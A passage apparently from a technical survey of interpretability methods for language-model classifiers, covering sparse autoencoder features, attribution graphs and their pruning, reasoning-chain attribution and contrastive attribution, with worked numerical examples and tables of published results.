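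Keeping only the features lowered the top code's probability by 0.143 with one autoencoder and 0.462 with the other, whereas vectors rebuilt from random directions did not lower it. Wu and colleagues do not explain this strange result, and until someone does, a good sufficiency score for features in this model means little.

### Three classifiers, three rankings

More recent work applies sparse features to ordinary text classification. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which computes features at a single token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that computes them at every token. The detector of machine-written text by Dugan and colleagues also computes them at every token.

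| | ClassifSAE | SAEfarer | Text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it computes features | one summary token | every token, one layer | every token, four layers |
| Number of features | 20 kept for the explanation | 6,144, of which 8 are active per token | 65,536 before filtering |
| How it ranks them | by average activation in each class | by the predictions and errors on texts that activate them | by contribution to the score |
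| How it finds the words | integrated gradients | tokens where the feature is active | tokens where the feature is active |

The summary token in ClassifSAE is BERT's classification position or, in models that generate text, the last token before the label. Le Bail and colleagues train the autoencoder together with a small linear classifier that learns to reproduce the model's label from a small group of features. Training them together pushes the features that matter for the task into that group. They also penalize any feature that is active in more than 10% of the sentences in a training batch, because such features tend to duplicate each other.

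The disadvantage is that the active features all sit at the same token, which is usually not an informative word. Le Bail and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients to estimate how much each word raised a feature's activation. In one example, a model read a report on Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball and labelled it "World" instead of "Sports". Two of the three active features belonged to sport, but the third belonged to world news, and its activation came mainly from "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. This explains the error convincingly, but it depends on gradients that Le Bail and colleagues describe as noisy and often spread over many words, and they didn't test how accurately the gradients trace features back to words.

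Switching off a ClassifSAE feature in the sentences that activated it changed the label in 10 to 18% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 2 to 16% for a standard sparse autoencoder and 7 to 34% for a rival method that trains its concepts to have large effects. Most features are therefore not necessary for the label on their own, which was also true of many n-grams in the convolutional classifiers. Sentences that activated the same feature were more alike in meaning with ClassifSAE than with any of the other methods, so its features should be easier to name.

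SAEfarer avoids the gradient step because its features belong to particular tokens. Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrate it on a BERT model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The user chooses a predicted class and a true class, and the tool ranks the features by a proportion such as this one:

rank score = (articles that activate the feature, predicted business, actually science) / (all articles that activate the feature)

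If the user chooses only a predicted class, this is the purity measure from the convolutional classifiers, with the threshold just above zero. It's a good way to find features worth inspecting, such as those that accompany a certain kind of error, but it doesn't explain a single prediction. The ranking ignores how active a feature is, and it can't distinguish a feature that causes a prediction from one that occurs in the same articles. A feature for the names of sports reporters could score highly even if the classifier gave it no weight.

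Kerrigan and colleagues tested the tool with five PhD students who worked on interpretability. The students each explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Most of them wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which the first step of a trace would require. That list could be long, since a 40-token article has 320 activations. The students also asked for the full articles, because the short snippets often didn't show why a feature was active. A feature may respond differently when a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box without the rest of the article.

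### A detector built from its own explanation

The detector by Dugan and colleagues most closely resembles the convolutional trace. It max-pools each feature over the document and passes the results to a linear output layer. The features with the largest contributions form the explanation, and an interface shades the tokens on which each one is active. A penalty on the weights keeps the number of features manageable. In one version for general text, 65 features have nonzero weights, and about 42 are active in a typical document.

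This classifier replaces the neural detector instead of imitating it, so the contributions account for its whole score. Its performance depends on which model supplies the features. The table shows F1 on texts from the same collection as the training data and on two other test sets. Both feature-based classifiers use only features with reliable labels.

| Classifier | Same collection | COLING test set | RAID |
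|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of grammar and punctuation | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Neural detector (Gemma 2, retrained) | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Features from the retrained Gemma 2 | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Features from the original Gemma 2 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

Features from the retrained model nearly match the neural detector and, like it, perform poorly on the COLING test set. Features from the original model, which was never trained to detect machine-written text, perform much better there. A classifier that people can check was therefore more reliable on unfamiliar texts than the neural detector, at least on this test set.

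Many of the strongest features are very narrow. In peer reviews of scientific papers, one feature responds to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and only 11 written by people. Others respond to the words "thorough" or "potential", and a feature for sentences that start with "I" counts as evidence of a human author. The trace helps explain why every trained classifier was almost perfect on these reviews, even the one that counts grammar and punctuation. The people who run the detector need to know about formatting habits like these to decide whether they are a fair reason to accuse someone.

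Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the contributions predict what happens when the text changes. They had another language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time, then compared the change in the score with the feature's contribution. For the retrained model with reliable labels, the rank correlation was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on general text. On general text, the rewrites changed the chosen feature by 0.63 times its usual activation, but they also changed the other active features by an average of 0.27 times theirs, so some of the disagreement may come from the rewriting and not from the trace.

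### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A label usually describes the texts on which a feature is most active, but the text a reader wants explained is rarely one of these. Kerrigan and colleagues show that a feature's meaning can shift at lower activations. The highest activations of one feature in the news classifier all concern nuclear weapons. At lower activations, the same feature responds to "troops", to a "threat" from Pakistan, and to a prime minister who plans to get "back" into politics. Another feature is most active on the space shuttle, but at lower activations it responds to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

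A reader who sees the label "nuclear weapons" next to an article about a prime minister will think that the classifier has misunderstood the article, when it may only have detected something vaguely political. The odd-one-out test can't detect this problem because it uses only highly active snippets. A tool could reduce the problem by showing where the current activation falls in the feature's usual range, with examples from the same part of the range.

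Dugan and colleagues address the problem when they write the labels. A language model writes each label from snippets that span the feature's whole range of activations, then uses the label to rank 50 new documents by how strongly it expects them to activate the feature. The detector keeps a feature only if the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is above 0.7. On general text, about 16,900 of the retrained model's 29,500 features with a positive score passed.

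Even these labels can be too broad. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" appears nowhere else in the test documents. The label "the word Tom" will then get a perfect score. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into text-search patterns and compared the matches with the real activations. About half of the labels fitted almost perfectly, while the other half covered words on which the feature was not active. In such cases, the highlighted tokens are more trustworthy than the label because they come directly from the activations.

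### What the reconstruction leaves out

The autoencoders of Dugan and colleagues fail to reproduce between 1.4 and 15.5% of the variation in the token vectors. These percentages don't measure how much the missing part affects a label. In an invented example, an autoencoder reconstructs the vector (10, −1) as (10, 1). The squared error is only 4% of the vector's squared length. But if the output weights are 0.05 and 1, the true score is −0.5 and the reconstruction's score is 1.5. The features would then explain a positive prediction, although the classifier's prediction was negative.

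A low error doesn't show that the features are useful either. The features from the original Gemma 2 had the larger errors, between 7.2 and 15.5%, but did far better on the COLING test set. That detector's classifier uses only the features, so the error can't distort the explanation. DILA's decision layer uses the dense vectors, including the part the features miss, so the error can distort the explanation there.

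Le Bail and colleagues use a more relevant measure of the error. They replace the summary token's vector with its reconstruction from the 20 features and check whether the label stays the same. The label stayed the same for 96 to 98% of the sentences, averaged over four datasets, but for only 91% with one model on tweet sentiment. When the label changes, the features describe a different prediction from the one the model made. The check needs only one more run of the model's last layers, so a tool could do it for every text and warn the reader when the label changes.

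### Features without a trigger word

A classifier might use features of a text that don't depend on any particular word. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan and tries another. A feature that responds to "wait" will find many cases, but it will miss someone who finds the road blocked and turns back, and it will wrongly respond to "Please wait by the entrance".

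Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. They examined 1,000 random features of this kind and 1,000 from a standard token-level autoencoder. Of the passage-level features, 34.8% represented a stable idea that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain, compared with 17.2% of the token-level features. When they removed the telltale words from passages about backtracking, the passage-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%.

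Such a feature has no single position to highlight. We can still divide its activation among the tokens, because the autoencoder only adds and multiplies before the final step. For a passage of L tokens, a positive activation is:

fᵢ = (eᵢ·x₁ + eᵢ·x₂ + … + eᵢ·x_L) / L + constant

Each token's share is eᵢ·xₜ / L. In a passage of 256 tokens, most shares will probably be tiny, so a list of the top three words would leave out nearly everything that made the feature active. It would be more accurate to highlight the whole passage and use the label to describe what it has in common with other passages. The label therefore matters much more here than for a feature like "thorough", where the highlighted word is enough to explain the feature.

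None of these studies has yet traced a single classification through passage-level features. Wang and colleagues used such features to sort scientific papers into eight fields, with 82.9% accuracy on papers from later years than the training data. They got this result with an autoencoder that learns to predict the neighbouring passage, the most accurate of the five they compared. Its features depend even less on exact wording, so they would be even harder to trace back to words. Another approach is to use graphs that link features across layers to follow a feature back to the earlier features that activated it.

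## Following the strongest paths through many layers

A sparse feature close to the output can be as hard to explain as the label itself. Its activation comes from features in earlier layers, and theirs from features earlier still, so the trace has to repeat its two steps at every layer until it reaches the words. The result is a graph in which each *node* is a unit at one position in the text, and each *edge* has an estimate of how much the earlier node added to the later one. Even a short text produces too many nodes and edges to read, so the software removes the weak ones.

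### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic build such *attribution graphs*. Each graph explains one next-word prediction, and a classification can be one of these. If a prompt contains a film review and asks for its sentiment, the label is the next word, and the score of the word "positive" takes the place of the class score.

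Besides attention heads, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The method deals with the two differently.

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which sparse features take over the work of the feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the text. Add whatever the features fail to reproduce as fixed *error nodes*, and fix the attention weights at their original values. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this text.
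3. Compute the edges. The edge from feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the weight that connects the two on this text.
4. Prune the graph.

Without the corrections in step 2, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts.

An edge is a contribution to a later feature rather than to a class score, and that feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a feature for unfavourable reviews receives 1.2 from "dull", 0.8 from "plot" and −0.5 from "charming", its input is 1.5.

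To decide what to prune, the method ignores the signs and turns these edges into shares of their total size, which are 48%, 32% and 20%. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds up the paths:

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of all shares, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. If the feature accounts for half of the influence on the word "negative", "dull" contributes 24% through it and "charming" contributes 10%. The default setting keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

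Ignoring the signs helps keep counter-evidence in the pruned graph, because "charming" counts as influential even though it worked against the feature. But a graph for one output word mixes two kinds of evidence. When the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", one path ran from "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of several sports, including football. Another ran from "Michael Jordan" and raised the score of basketball while lowering that of football. A graph for the label "positive" will similarly include features that raise the scores of all sentiment words, and these features don't explain why the model chose "positive".

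### When the weak paths decide the label

Pruning by size can remove the evidence that decided the prediction. Suppose the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative" is the sum of the contributions from 32 paths. Two strong paths contribute 1.0 each, and 30 weak paths contribute −0.1 each.

| Paths kept | Share of total size | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strongest | 40% | 2.0 | 0.88 |
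| 22 strongest | 80% | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| All 32 | 100% | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The model classifies the text as "negative", but the two strongest paths form a clear, readable explanation for "positive". Even a graph that keeps 80% of the total path size gives a tie. The kept paths are guaranteed to favor the model's answer only if the size of the final score exceeds the total size of the removed paths, and in this graph both are 1.0.

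Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph leaves out with a *completeness* score, the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58. Completeness ignores whether an input is positive or negative, so it can't show whether the 42% of input missing from the smallest graph mostly cancels out or mostly pushes in one direction.

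Error nodes leave a different kind of gap. They feed into other nodes but have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a message with scrambled spelling that asked for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. A moderator who wants to know why a model blocked a deliberately misspelled post could have the same problem.

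Fixing the attention weights also hides why the model attends to particular words. The same model correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph led from the answer back to the letter "B" in the question, but didn't show how the model identified 1945, the year beside it, as correct. This matters for classification because prompts often list the possible labels as lettered options. The graph may then lead to the letter next to the chosen label and show little about the review's influence. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention weights through pairs of interacting features and adds the result to the graph.

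The graphs also show only active features. If a feature would have prevented the model's answer but was suppressed, it does not appear in the graph, much as "not" did not appear in the convolutional traces.

### Testing the edges

To check the edges, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. Over 20 prompts, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. This correlation is good, but part of it comes from the set-up. When the attention weights are fixed, two features joined by a direct edge are connected by fixed weights, so the edge is almost bound to pass. Checking whether the effect continues along a chain is a stronger test.

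When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer. The longest chains, which readers most need a graph to follow, are therefore the least certain. To change the output noticeably, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of switching them off. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

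Anthropic has since released tools for other researchers to make these graphs, so many more people can now produce a readable graph than can check one thoroughly.

### Six parts or 150

A direct comparison of readable and robust graphs comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Instead of training a replacement, they split the model's own weight matrices into about 10,000 simple pieces called *subcomponents*. The edge between two pieces is:

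edge = (∂aₜ/∂aₛ) × aₛ × gₛ

Together, the first two factors are gradient times activation, excluding effects that pass through other pieces. The last factor, gₛ, measures how much the prediction depends on the earlier piece, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown.", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the graph for this prediction with two methods, each of which looks for a small set of pieces that still predicts "her". The looser method switches off everything outside the set and checks the prediction. The stricter method also switches the removed pieces back on, fully or partly, in random combinations and in combinations found by searching for those that damage the prediction most. If the removed pieces don't matter, none of these changes should affect the prediction much.

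| Test | Looser pruning | Stricter pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces kept | 6 | 150 |
| "Her" with the removed pieces off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| "Her" with random combinations of them on | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| "Her" with the most damaging combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece graph gives a convincing explanation. One path carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Someone who saw only this graph and its 0.895 would have no reason to think anything was missing.

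The story is right about its two paths, which are almost exactly the two strongest in the large graph, but it wrongly implies that the rest of the graph doesn't matter. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to raise "her" but not to suppress the pathways that predict other words. Under the looser method they don't need to, because it switches those pathways off along with everything else. The top-k list has the same problem, but here the reader also has a removal test that seems to confirm the list.

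Loosely pruned graphs often predict the right word with more confidence than the full model, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. This doesn't distinguish the two methods here, because the 150-piece graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000. Both searches reward a high probability for "her", so both tend to drop whatever lowers it.

Their bracket example is more convincing because it includes a test on the full model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. The strictly pruned graph has 158 pieces, five of which pass on what the attention heads in layer 1 collect. Removing these five pieces from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the graph, with everything outside it switched off, left the probability at about 1.000. It fell to 0.021 only when the search could switch outside pieces back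 on. The ordinary removal test had therefore missed pieces that the full model depends on.

For a third prompt, "The prince lost his crown.", the looser method again found six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with those six, the model predicted "his". The model seems to default to the male pronoun unless something in the text contradicts it, so highlighting "prince" would probably overstate how much that word contributed to the prediction.

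These results don't establish 150 as the true number of pieces, because the strict graph still fell from the model's 0.586 to 0.443 after a search of only four steps, and longer searches do more damage. But requiring complete robustness could be too strict, because a search can also exploit random noise in pieces that are irrelevant in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be, but they suggest requiring robustness to the changes that people would realistically make.

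Bushnaq and colleagues also expect the problem to affect most methods that find important parts by switching off the rest. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, so we don't know how large the gap usually is. Anthropic's pruning ranks nodes instead of searching for a set that preserves the output, but its completeness score doesn't test for this problem either. A person can read the six-piece graph, but it leaves out most of what the prediction depends on. The 150-piece graph is much more faithful, but even Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to understand all of it.

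### When the model reasons before it answers

A language model may write several sentences before it names a class, and those sentences also influence the label. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that includes their influence. The nodes in its graph are pieces of text from the prompt and the model's output, not internal units. Any existing attribution method can supply the direct influence of each piece on later ones. CAGE sets negative influences to zero, scales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece sum to 1, and passes them back to the prompt.

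Suppose a review contains "I checked my watch twice" and "The ending disappoints". The model writes "The viewer was bored" and then "negative". The influences in the table are invented.

| Source | On "The viewer was bored" | On "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked my watch twice" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "The ending disappoints" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "The viewer was bored" | – | 0.6 |

Direct attribution measures only the prompt's direct influence on the label, so it ranks the ending (0.3) above the watch (0.1). CAGE adds the influence that passes through the model's own sentence. The watch then gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the ending gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the watch ranks first.

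Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems, long questions that need several steps, and listing facts from the prompt. They removed prompt sentences one after another, starting with the most influential, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons in each of three tables, which cover four models, five ways of computing the direct influences and two ways of scoring the fall. The average improvement in each table was between 11 and 16%.

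The 120 wins are strong evidence that the model's own sentences belong in the explanation. But the wins are not fully independent, since the two scores come from the same kind of removal test, and some margins are tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. Walker and Ewetz also checked whether explanations of maths answers covered the sentences that mattered and ignored inserted ones that read "Unrelated sentence." CAGE did slightly less well there, winning 17 of 20 comparisons, and its best average coverage was 0.635 out of 1.

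Removing a sentence from the prompt shows whether the output depends on it, but not which path the influence took, because the removal affects every path from that sentence at once. To test whether the watch affected the label through "The viewer was bored", one would have to change that sentence, keep the prompt the same and see whether the label changed.

CAGE's graphs also leave out counter-evidence. Walker and Ewetz found that negative influences make the sums unstable over several steps, with signs flipping and values growing out of control. Leaving them out improved the removal scores, but these scores mainly measure how well a method finds sentences that support the output. If a model answers straight away with a one-word label, CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution because there are no intermediate sentences to include.

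### Why the model chose the wrong word

A reader who disagrees with a label usually wants to know why the model preferred it to the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, explain this difference directly:

score to explain = score of the wrong word − score of the right word

Evidence that raises both words equally cancels out in the difference, which solves the problem of features that raise every sentiment word. Tan and colleagues pass the difference back through the model with a version of relevance propagation adapted to transformers. They then draw a graph of the strongest connections, keeping 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers. If ten such cuts in a row were independent, only about 20% of the relevance (0.85¹⁰) would still lie on complete paths.

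They applied this to failures of small language models on benchmarks for instruction following, maths, programming and agentic tasks, with inputs averaging more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would correct the failure. They found a clear pair in only 17 to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. A classifier with fixed labels avoids much of this difficulty because the wrong and right labels are known.

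On three of the benchmarks, the highlighted input words alone made most of the selected failures understandable. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even with the graph. One model continued "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4" with a 0 instead of a 1, and highlighted words can't show where a calculation went wrong. Two of the researchers judged whether each failure was explained, so these results measure how plausible the explanations seemed to them.

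The graph did help in a case where the model had to repeat a request and then give its answer, starting with double angle brackets. It instead wrote "First", the opening word of an instruction in the prompt. The highlights showed strong evidence for both the brackets and "First". In the graph, the evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" at layer 16, but the evidence for "First" grew more in later layers and ended up stronger.

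Tan and colleagues also found that masking about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from predicting the wrong word. This is good evidence that those tokens led the model to prefer the wrong word, and it gives users a hint about which part of a prompt to rewrite.

The most common failure, however, was giving too little weight to a word that should have mattered. When asked for a travel plan without commas, a model with 600 million parameters wrote a comma after its first few words, and the word "commas" in the instruction had barely counted against it. A removal test can't find such a word, because removing it has almost no effect. Tan and colleagues found it by running a larger model on the same text. In that model, "commas" clearly counted against the comma.
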